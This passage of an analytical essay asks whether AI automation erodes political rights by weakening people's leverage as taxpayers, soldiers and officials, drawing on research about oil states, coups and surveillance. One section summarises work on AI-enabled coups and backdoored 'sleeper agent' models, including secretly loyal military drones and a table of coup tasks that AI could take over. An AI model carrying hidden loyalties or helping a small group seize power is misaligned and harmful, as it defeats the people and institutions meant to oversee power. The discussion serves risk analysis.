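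A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on capital could still have a financial reason to invest in its people. Suppose a school program costs $10 billion and raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by $50 billion. At a 30 percent tax rate, it brings in $15 billion, however much the government collects from corporations. The program therefore pays for itself as long as it prepares people for work that machines can't do. But a government short of money might still prefer to subsidize data centers if they brought in more revenue.

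A government can have less to fear from losing people's taxes even as those taxes grow. Suppose national income quadruples from $100 billion to $400 billion while the labor share falls from 60 to 20 percent. Taxes on labor rise from $18 billion to $24 billion, and taxes on capital rise from $6 billion to $48 billion. The government would have more reason than before to want the taxes on labor, but without them it would still have twice its entire original budget.

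If there is a tipping point, it comes when a government can pay for what it needs to stay in power without taxing work. Suppose the army, police, officials and interest on debt cost $10 out of every $100 of national income. A 15 percent tax on capital income would cover this once labor's share of national income fell below a third. A 25 percent tax would cover it at a labor share of 60 percent. The tipping point therefore depends on tax policy as much as on automation, and a government that wanted to end its dependence on workers might be able to do so by raising taxes on capital, without further automation.

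### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are the main evidence that governments serve people less when they don't need their taxes. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for how democratic it was. Dependence on oil exports predicted a lower score five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points.

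Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Ross argues that this is because farming employs more people and the money mostly goes to private sellers, not the state. Oil also did more harm in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, new oil exports worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

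Ross also tested whether taxes explain oil's effect on democracy. Countries that relied more on taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, but including these taxes in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent, leaving most of it unexplained. The benefit of taxes faded within two or three years, and Ross concludes that people respond to tax increases right away or not at all. Because the measure includes taxes on corporate profits, the analysis cannot show whether taxing workers does more for democracy than taxing companies.

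The overall result is also less secure than its fame suggests. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared each country only with itself over time. The effect also shrank by about 60 percent when Ross allowed separately for the Arabian Peninsula.

In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo mainly compared countries with themselves over time. They used histories of resource income and government going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on resources. They found no general tendency, and many of their results suggested that relying on resources slightly helped democracy. One explanation is that badly governed countries develop few other industries, so they can be both autocratic and dependent on oil even if oil didn't cause the autocracy.

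Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at this long period as a whole hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poor countries and kept much of the profit. After governments nationalized the industry, they received the money, and oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. If they are right, a rich industry hinders democracy only when its money reaches the government without passing through citizens.

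Other researchers have studied oil discoveries instead of reliance on oil, since how well a country is governed affects discoveries less. Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

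The effect also varies by region and over time. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman 2010) concludes that fears for countries with an established oil industry are exaggerated, because even large increases in their mineral income make little difference to how democratic they are. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbors, according to Thad Dunning's research, as described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

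On balance, oil money seems to help existing dictatorships survive more than it destroys established democracies. This is mildly reassuring for countries that are democratic when AI progress stalls, but less so for people already living under autocracy, because a new source of revenue could make their rulers harder to remove.

Oil states also show that people can live well without having much influence. The Intelligence Curse contrasts Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Omanis could not vote their ruler out, but they got hospitals and schools, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, argue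 that autocrats with oil share the money when they fear a revolt.

### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway depended on oil more than Iran or Ecuador did in Ross's figures, yet oil had no visible effect on its democracy. The country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted in The Intelligence Curse, also credits an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a press that scrutinized the government. Norway put its oil money into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person.

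But Norway is an imperfect test of whether institutions can replace the tax bargain, because it never stopped taxing its people. Personal income tax and social security contributions still provide 45 percent of its tax revenue, close to the OECD average of 49 percent. They make up a smaller share of total government income, because the state also receives income from its oil fields and the fund. Norwegians kept both their old institutions and their role as taxpayers, and either could have protected them.

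Venezuela shows the risk of relying on elections alone. It was a democracy for about forty years while oil largely funded its government, but Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro then dismantled that democracy. However, Venezuela's institutions developed while the state relied on oil money, whereas Norway built its institutions before it had any. Most rich democracies would resemble Norway in this respect if AI stalled, since they built their institutions while they depended on taxes from work.

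### What happens when a government starts asking for taxes

Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effects of taxes from those of other differences. Weigel's field experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo comes closer. In 2016 a provincial government began its first serious attempt to collect property tax in the city of Kananga. In randomly chosen neighborhoods among the city's 356, collectors went door to door to register property owners and ask them to pay. In the others, owners were still supposed to go to the tax office, and almost none did.

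In the neighborhoods that collectors visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1 percent in the rest. Residents of the visited neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. Participating cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. Weigel measured participation an average of about eight months after the collectors came and found no sign that the effect was fading.

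People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who had not. Participants tended to be people the government had registered. Most comments at the meetings asked for better services or more say in exchange for future taxes. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" This fits the idea of a bargain, because people who have not yet paid still have something to withhold. But some people who had already paid also took part, which bargaining alone doesn't explain. The campaign may also have persuaded people that the government was competent enough to be worth pressing.

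ICTD, a research center that studies taxation in developing countries, judges the wider evidence for this effect to be substantial, including comparisons between countries, case studies and survey experiments. Still, the Kananga experiment is weak evidence about automation. Weigel measured what people demanded, but not whether the government gave them more power. Residents could refuse to pay the collector at their door, but employees can't refuse a tax that their company deducts from their pay. The experiment also introduced a tax where there had been almost none. People who have voted and complained for generations might keep doing so even if their taxes fell.

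Mowshowitz doubts the link between taxes and representation partly because of Mitt Romney's remark about "the 47%". While running for president in 2012, Romney told donors that 47 percent of Americans paid no income tax and would vote for his opponent no matter what. Those people had the same votes as everyone else. Most of them paid payroll or sales taxes, or had paid income tax earlier in their lives, so the example is not decisive. But together with the small, short-lived tax effect that Ross found, it suggests that taxes are a minor source of influence in countries where people can already vote.

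### Whether AI profits would work like oil

The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose definition of a rentier state Ross uses, gave three conditions for one: foreigners pay the money, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people help to produce it. A partly automated economy doesn't fit these conditions well. Most firms sell largely to customers at home and still need workers. Their profits belong to private owners, so the government has to tax those profits.

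That last difference is large. In the economy with a labor share of 20 percent, the government collects $18 from each $100 of income, and only $6 of that comes from wages. Under the production formula used earlier, if everybody stopped working and the elasticity of substitution was 0.5, output would fall to zero and the government would lose all its revenue. If the elasticity was 2, machines alone would still produce $64, and a 15 percent tax on that would raise $9.60. The government would lose 47 percent of its revenue, although wages had provided only a third. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages therefore understates how much a government depends on workers. An oil state can lose most of its workforce and still export oil, as long as the few people who run the wells keep working.

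Companies that sell AI fit Beblawi's conditions better. They employ few people for the money they make, and American ones sell worldwide. But a plateau could reduce their profits, because if nobody can build a better model, competitors will eventually catch up and prices should fall. Growiec and colleagues likewise expect AI software's share of income to fade under partial automation, so most capital income would come from factories, robots and computer hardware. Ownership of these would probably be less concentrated than ownership of AI companies, though the owners would still be much wealthier than most workers.

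A government that depends on companies' taxes may have to keep those companies content. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers historically gave the most influence to people whose wealth was easiest to move. On this view, AI companies would have a lot of influence. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies already avoid taxes by transferring ownership of software and other intangible assets to branches in low-tax countries. Moving is harder for a worker with a house and children at school.

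Ireland shows how a democracy can act when it relies on a few companies for much of its revenue. Corporate tax provides over a fifth of its tax revenue, and ten companies, most of them American, pay more than half of that. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government fought the order in court and lost in 2024. It was protecting its reputation with investors, who also bring jobs, so many voters could reasonably have agreed with it. But if machines did most of the work, a government might have the same reason to please such companies even when they employed few of its citizens.

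Companies might sometimes bargain for things that citizens want, such as reliable courts and protection from arbitrary seizure. They have much less reason to insist on free elections, which could bring higher taxes. A government that depends on companies could be restrained without being answerable to its people.

### Taxes on AI and capital

Several proposals from 2026 aim to replace the revenue governments would lose from taxes on work. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to develop a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually charge for them by the million. With a 10 percent tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. The tax would go to the customer's country, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

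Companies would have an incentive to report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud providers that run the models check the figures, in up to three stages:

1. The provider tries to verify the number of tokens without access to the model's inner workings.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. Norway uses a similar method to tax oil companies.
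3. If that fails too, the AI company has to let auditors examine how the model produced its output.

Nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would require the third, which companies are likely to resist. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. Countries that introduced the tax might face retaliation, as the United States threatened when European governments taxed digital services.

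The tax would also do little to slow the replacement of workers. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay nothing. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first but eventually to become irrelevant, because the income it taxes will shrink as a share of the economy. They favor taxing capital in general, including computers and robots, and distributing the proceeds as a universal basic income. They think this would probably require international cooperation, because owners can move capital abroad.

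Taxes on AI could preserve public revenue without preserving citizens' leverage, because citizens could not withhold a tax that companies pay. Irwin and colleagues warn that states living on taxes from AI could end up like rentier states, and they propose passing a token tax before that happens. But a token tax would also make governments partly dependent on revenue from AI, and passing it early would not stop a later government from redirecting the money.

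Taxing work less might do more for workers. Mowshowitz suggests that governments will eventually want to abolish most income taxes on human labor, because high taxes on wages now encourage firms to automate. Suppose a worker costs an employer $100 and a machine can do the job for $80. At the OECD's average tax rate of 35.1 percent, the worker takes home about $65. If the government abolished these taxes, the firm could pay the worker the same $65, which is less than the machine costs. The worker would keep the job and the ability to strike, but would no longer be a taxpayer. The evidence that paying taxes gives people influence is fairly weak, so this could be a good trade for workers who do something others need.

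Another option is to give people capital instead of income from a tax. Under "universal basic capital", which Growiec and colleagues also discuss, everyone would receive a right to a share of the income from capital but couldn't sell that right. They suspect that a tax on capital would give owners more reason to evade it and to lobby for smaller payments to the public. Any influence people gained over companies would depend on whether the shares came with votes. A government could also cancel the shares, unless people had some other way to stop it.

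Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a public oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans had no oil or income tax to withhold in response, but they could vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature kept paying less than that.

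## Whether governments still need soldiers, police and officials

A government that can manage without taxes on wages still needs people to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human soldiers and police limit what a ruler can do. Their families and neighbors belong to the population, so a government that badly mistreats that population risks its own troops overthrowing it, or standing aside while others do. Commanders and individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders, even if they don't want to change the government.

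Refusal can matter even when few people openly disobey. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and one commander later testified to ignoring an order to drag lawmakers out. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had met and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the vote was possible partly because of the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

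Partial automation could weaken these checks sooner than workers' economic leverage. When machines make workers more productive, firms often want to expand, which is why the railway signallers gained leverage on a busier network. But a ruler who wants to clear a square or close a parliament needs only a certain amount of force, so once machines supply part of it, fewer people have to agree to supply the rest. War is an exception, because a country fighting another army wants all the force it can get.

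### How many people have to obey

Suppose a ruler gives an unlawful order to a force of 100 people, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of obeying. The chance that at least k of them obey is

P = Σ C(100, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(100 − i), summed from i = k to 100

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of 100. The result depends heavily on k, the number of people the ruler needs:

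| People the ruler needs | Chance that enough obey |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.002% |
| 40 | 2% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 20 | 99% |
| 10 | More than 99.9999% |

About 30 people will usually obey, so the ruler's success depends on whether he needs more or fewer than that. Machines that cut the number needed from 50 to 40 hardly help him. Cutting it from 40 to 20 turns almost certain failure into almost certain success, and cutting it further adds very little. The check that possible refusal places on the ruler can therefore disappear while the force still needs 20 people, and a country might get little warning.

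Real soldiers watch one another and hear the same news, so they do not decide independently. Suppose that half the time the regime looks secure and each member has a 55 percent chance of obeying, while the rest of the time it looks doomed and the chance is 5 percent. The average is still 30 percent, but a ruler who needs 50 people now succeeds 43 percent of the time, and one who needs 10 succeeds 51 percent of the time. Automation makes much less difference than it would if soldiers decided independently, mainly because the large force was already a poor safeguard.

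Rulers can also vet the people they rely on. If a ruler needs ten people and vetting can find ten who are each 95 percent likely to obey, all ten will do so 60 percent of the time, compared with a chance of about 1 in 170,000 for ten people chosen at random. With five more people like this, the chance that at least ten obey is above 99.9 percent. Finding 15 very loyal people among 100 may be feasible, but finding 50 probably is not.

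Governments were choosing soldiers and commanders for their loyalty long before AI. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against protesters in Beijing, so the army went in under other commanders, along with troops from elsewhere in the country. But choosing for loyalty can fail. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow counted on the KGB's elite Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building, and its officers refused.

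The example also assumes that people who refuse go home. If they keep their weapons, 70 refusers might well stop 30 loyal colleagues, so a ruler would need machines that could deter or defeat the rest of the army.

### Mass armies and the right to vote

If governments gave people political rights in return for military service, those rights could become less secure when armies need fewer people. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible and so encouraged governments to extend rights. Hariri and Wingender recount in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* that this incentive weakened once tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete.

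The evidence that technology determined the size of armies is fairly good. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, armies lived largely off the land they crossed, and one of several million would soon have starved. In wars after 1859, when France first made major military use of railways, the great powers' forces were on average about two million larger than before, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share fell by about as much after 1970, when precise long-range missiles had become practical. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, produced no comparable jump across the great powers.

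The later decline is harder to explain with confidence. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and when Onorato and colleagues left both world wars out of their analysis, the link between cruise missiles and smaller forces disappeared.

Their data also provide little evidence on whether mass armies won people the vote. Democracies had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform than other countries, after adjusting for income and other differences. Governments might have granted votes to get soldiers, but people who already had a vote might also have been more willing to fight. Onorato and colleagues set out to explain the size of armies, so they did not try to separate these possibilities.

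*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on the right to vote and reports that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after two years of conscription. But conscription alone was not enough to secure the vote. Japan made conscription universal in 1873, and most Japanese men could not vote until 1925. Russia did the same in 1874 and remained an autocracy.

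Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and people in both countries still have the vote. Mass armies may have helped people win political rights without being necessary to keep them. This is only partly reassuring, because both countries still fill their armed forces with citizens who can refuse orders.

Modern weapons seem to have made autocracies harder to remove. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tracked the spread of 29 repressive military technologies through all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. These technologies spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender's summary of their research, reports that autocracies with weapons more advanced than the median autocracy's were half as likely to become democratic as less well-armed ones with similar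 incomes. Resistance to a regime made democracy more likely only where weapons had not outpaced the economy.

The proposed explanation is that advanced weapons let a small, loyal force hold off a large crowd. Rulers evidently gained from such weapons long before AI, without full automation. But the weapons still needed crews. Egypt's army had plenty of tanks in 2011 yet did not use them to crush the protests in Cairo, and President Mubarak resigned after 18 days.

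Von Knebel expects military automation to contribute less to the decline of democracy than the automation of ordinary work and rising inequality will. That ranking makes sense if AI eventually replaces most workers. But if AI progress stalls while economies still depend on people, the loss of military and police jobs could be the greater danger.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A ruler who can prevent a protest doesn't have to order soldiers to suppress it, an order they might refuse. The most detailed evidence on whether AI helps prevent protests predates the systems of 2025 and 2026. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They combined 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

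Unrest led the agencies to buy more software. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a large city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the variation in unrest that local weather could predict. Weather affects whether people protest but should not otherwise affect how much software the police buy. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

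It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect in places that already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. When they measured AI and surveillance cameras together, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals.

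A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This kind of partial automation could make police less likely to refuse orders, because an analyst who identifies a face on a screen may never confront the person.

The size of the effect on unrest is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

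Later work supports the general finding. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone had no reliable citywide effect. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protests within 200 meters, though some may have moved a few streets away.

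The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the authorities find organizers before a protest grows. This would work the same way as an employer moving one early union supporter out of a warehouse. The authorities would keep this advantage even if AI stopped improving, and more cities could still buy the existing systems.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could do much of their work instead. They describe three dangers:

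- **Loyal systems.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that follows the leader's orders even when they are illegal.
- **Secret loyalties.** People who build AI for a government or army secretly design it to serve them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills a coup requires. If AI stopped improving, exclusive access would probably fade as competitors caught up, although whoever owned the most computers could still run the most copies of the AI.

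Simple forms of secret loyalty would remain possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Someone with access to the software for a fleet of military drones might similarly make the drones reject their commanders' orders on a chosen day. Hiding a loyalty through years of audits and carrying it over into every new system would be much harder.

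How far AI could replace soldiers and officials depends on the task. If AI had stopped improving in late 2026, the division might have looked roughly like this:

| Task in a coup | What existing AI could do |
|---|---|
| Finding and following opponents | Most of it |
| Drafting plans, orders and propaganda | Most of it |
| Disrupting communications and rival forces' equipment | Much of it, with some experts |
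| Attacking from the air | Much of it, with people to arm and repair the drones |
| Searching buildings and arresting people | Little |
| Guarding prisoners and holding a city for months | Little |

A small group would still need people on the ground, but perhaps not many. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups succeed when the plotters convince the rest of the army that they are bound to win. Existing AI could help them do this, for example by faking a general's voice or flooding the news with false reports of surrender. The government's defenders could use AI too, but they might have only a few hours to expose the fakes.

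Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to require that AI used in the military and government obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. This could replace part of the check that human soldiers provide. But whoever controls the software could remove these rules from every machine at once, whereas a ruler has to win over human soldiers at least unit by unit. The safeguard would therefore depend on the people who approve changes to the software, and there might be very few of them.

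### The people behind the machines

Drones have not made armed forces small. In 2011 the US Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Ukraine used drones on an enormous scale, but still had about 880,000 people in its armed forces in early 2025 and was conscripting more. People had to launch, arm and repair the drones, deliver supplies and hold territory.

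But Ukraine was fighting a large army. A ruler who faces mostly unarmed citizens needs far less equipment and fewer people to support it. Support staff may also have little chance to refuse. For example, a mechanic who services a drone may not know that its operator will later use it against a crowd.

A strike by mechanics also takes time to have an effect. In the earlier example of a fleet that nobody repairs, 97 percent of the machines would still work after three days, but fewer than 3 percent after a year. Mechanics who stop work when a coup begins will probably be too late to prevent it, but they could make it very difficult for the new rulers to hold the country for a year.

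Surveillance depends on people who know their neighborhoods. China employs "grid workers", who each watch over an assigned area and report incidents through an app. Chinese institutions have pursued AI systems to manage unrest since the start of 2025, and many of these systems use the grid workers' reports, according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) describes a police patent in Fujian province for detecting "potential mass incidents" early by combining official reports with data from cameras and acoustic sensors.

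A grid worker can protect a neighbor by leaving something out of a report. But the government may learn about it from a camera or another worker, and anyone who leaves out too much risks attracting attention. Local knowledge gives these workers leverage mainly if many of them withhold it together, and the systems they supply with information make it harder to organize.

### Replacing officials

Unarmed civil servants can block a ruler. In 1972, President Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters refused, and the treasury secretary supported him. If software chose whom to audit, someone with access to its settings might be able to target the same people without asking anyone else.

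Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate administration partly because it is cheaper and partly because rival states will do it. Control is another attraction, because AI that stays under its owners' control does not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience. Most citizens would benefit from less corruption, so this kind of automation is hard to oppose.

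Even crude automation can get around officials' objections. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' incomes by averaging their annual earnings, then demanded that many of them repay benefits. The automated system could handle 20,000 cases a week, about as many as staff had previously checked in a year. Some employees warned that the method was producing false debts, but the system kept sending demands. The government abandoned the method after a legal challenge in 2019 and repaid more than A$700 million. The scheme used only simple arithmetic, so a plateau in AI would not prevent another like it.

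Several governments have more recently turned to AI to save on staff, with mixed results. The American tax agency lost about a quarter of its workforce in early 2025, and the treasury secretary told Congress that better technology, including AI, could offset the effect on tax collection. Most of the employees who left had taken offers to resign or lost their jobs in budget cuts, so AI had not yet taken over their work. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported that an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their working time. A separate trial at Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no clear evidence that the time saved made staff more productive.

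Some governments have given AI more official roles. In February 2025, the Futian district of Shenzhen, China, introduced 70 "AI digital employees" for tasks such as checking documents, under human supervision. That September, Albania made an AI system called Diella a minister and said the system would take over decisions on public contracts. People still built and ran Diella, so corruption could move from the officials who award contracts to whoever controls the software.

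Officials who handle the difficult cases left after automation may keep their leverage, because their office can't run normally without them. But a ruler may not care whether it runs normally. A government that wants to cut off an opponent's pension needs one person with access to the payment system, not the thousands who answer pensioners' questions.

Officials are harder to bypass when the law requires a particular person's approval. In January 2021, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's election result. Raffensperger refused. Better software would not have given Trump another way to get Raffensperger's approval. Laws that require human approval could preserve this kind of check even if AI became able to do the whole job. But a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law, or choose a more obedient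 official before the next election.

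## Whether labor leverage is what sustains political rights

Laws and elections protect people only while those in power have some reason to respect those laws and elections. Arguments for gradual disempowerment assume that much of this reason comes from people's labor. This assumption combines the claim that people won political rights because the powerful needed their work or feared their unrest with the claim that people keep those rights for the same reason. One claim could be true without the other. For example, strikes could have helped win the vote a century ago but have little to do with why people still have it. If AI stalls, the claim about keeping rights will matter mainly to people in existing democracies, while the claim about winning them will matter to people under autocracy.

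### Why elites might extend the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known model of how unrest leads to democracy, in work published from 2000 onward. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that wants a share of the elite's wealth. The poor can usually do little to get it, but occasionally a war or a depression makes revolt possible. The elite can then use force, hand out money or extend the vote.

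The elite lose less by handing out money than by sharing power, but the poor have little reason to trust that the payments will continue, because nothing stops the elite from ending them once the crisis has passed. If the poor can vote, they can set taxes even when there is no crisis, so their advantage lasts.

A simplified version shows when the elite has to go that far. Let T be the most the elite can pay each poor household in a year, q the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and β what a dollar next year is worth today. If the elite pays only in years when people could revolt, then at the moment of a threat its promise is worth

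T + βqT/(1 − β)

Under democracy the household receives T every year, which is worth T/(1 − β).

Suppose T is $1,000, β is 0.9, and a revolt would be worth $6,000 to each household after allowing for its dangers. If revolt is possible one year in ten, the elite's promise is worth only $1,900, so the poor would rather revolt. Democracy is worth $10,000, so extending the vote prevents the revolt. If revolt is possible six years in ten, the promise is worth $6,400, and the elite can stay in power by paying whenever a revolt is possible. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had a powerful socialist movement, got a welfare state long before it got full democracy.

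The model implies that people whose leverage shrinks may lose the vote while still receiving some money. If automation lowered the value of a revolt from $6,000 to $1,500, a promise worth $1,900 would be enough to prevent one, even where revolt was rarely possible. The elite would still give people money from time to time, much as some oil states do, but would not need to let them vote.

Some politicians did see extending the vote as a way to avoid revolt, as the model assumes. Von Knebel quotes Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, who said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But fear of revolt cannot explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 even though nobody expected them to revolt.

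Acemoglu and Robinson also consider how democracy ends. The elite can mount a coup, which damages the economy, and will do so if it would lose less from the damage than it would save in taxes. The inequality p × D > C applies here too, where C is the taxes and D includes the damage people could do by refusing to work for the new regime.

### What automation does to the threat and the stakes

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that full automation would give elites less reason to accept democracy. The public would be less threatening, because machines could suppress protests and do the work that strikers and conscripts might refuse. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy. Many people would live on government payments and might vote for much more redistribution, while elites would no longer benefit from a healthy and educated workforce. Garfinkel adds that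 most states in the past five thousand years were dictatorships, so two centuries of progress toward democracy could easily reverse.

Partial automation would not make strikes useless if people still did bottleneck work, but it could make protests much easier to suppress, because suppression requires far less than full automation. Elites would still gain something from schools as long as the economy needed skilled people, but they might have more to lose from democracy because voters could tax their much larger incomes.

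Suppose democratic voters tax capital income 10 percentage points more heavily than an elite government would. This costs the owners of capital $4 of every $100 in national income if labor receives 60 percent of that income, and $8 if labor receives 20 percent. Under the production formula with an elasticity of 0.5, a strike by half the workforce would reduce output by 37.5 percent in the first case and 16.7 percent in the second. The strikers would therefore do 78 percent less damage in the second case for each dollar that owners could save by ending democracy.

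After a plateau, workers could recover more than half of this loss. If the number of machines then quadrupled, the labor share would rise to 50 percent, the tax would cost owners $5, and the strike would cut output by 33 percent. But if machines mainly replaced people, adding more machines would weaken workers further.

The kind of wealth that owners hold also affects how much they fear voters. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) argues that owners are more willing to tolerate democracy when they can move their assets out of a government's reach. Boix expects AI to help, because digital know-how can move almost anywhere. Von Knebel is less hopeful, since data and computing power may turn out to resemble oil. Owners also cannot quickly move factories, robots or data centers abroad, so after a plateau they might have more reason to fear an election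 than Boix expects.

### Evidence that workers won democracy

In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2018), the sociologist Adaner Usmani tested whether countries become more democratic as ordinary people become better able to disrupt the economy. Usmani focuses on the lasting leverage that some jobs give people, and doubts that an occasional threat of rebellion is what matters. These jobs are in key industries, require scarce skills, or bring many workers together in one place. More people may move into such jobs as an economy develops.

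Usmani measured this capacity by the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, using data from dozens of countries over much of the modern period. He writes on the Marxist Sociology Blog that countries became more democratic as this share grew, other things being equal. A strong landlord class held democracy back. Education and democratic neighbors seemed to help, but the evidence for them was less consistent.

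This is good evidence that industrial work and democracy are connected, but Usmani's measure counts workers, not the damage they could do. When containers reduced the number of dockworkers, the measure fell even though those who remained could still close the ports. If democracy depends on workers' ability to cause disruption, a small workforce in bottleneck jobs might protect it as well as a large one. But if it depends on millions of workers building unions, joining parties and protesting, partial automation could be dangerous even when the economy still cannot run without people. Factories increased both the number of organized workers and the damage they could do, so it is difficult to tell which mattered more.

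Evidence about protest movements comes closer to showing who won democracy. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) report on all major mass movements against governments from 1900 to 2006, recording which social group dominated each movement and whether democracy followed. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers dominated the movement than when another group did or when there was no mass movement. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was mixed, and peasant movements rarely led to democracy. The advantage of urban groups was greater in urban societies and in more recent decades.

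Workers may have organized in places where democracy was already more likely. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study with data up to 2012, tests for this problem and finds that the link between industrial workers and democracy is particularly robust. But Dahlum and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. A movement with these advantages might succeed even if its members were easy to replace at work.

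Educated people also seem to have helped democratization. *Intellectuals and Democratization* (Kurzman and Leahey, 2011) found that countries with a larger share of university-educated adults made more progress toward democracy between 1989 and 1996. Its measures of the working class and the middle class also had significant effects. Intellectuals rarely threaten to stop the economy, so their influence probably came from ideas and organization. A plateau that left people few bottleneck jobs would not necessarily remove that influence.

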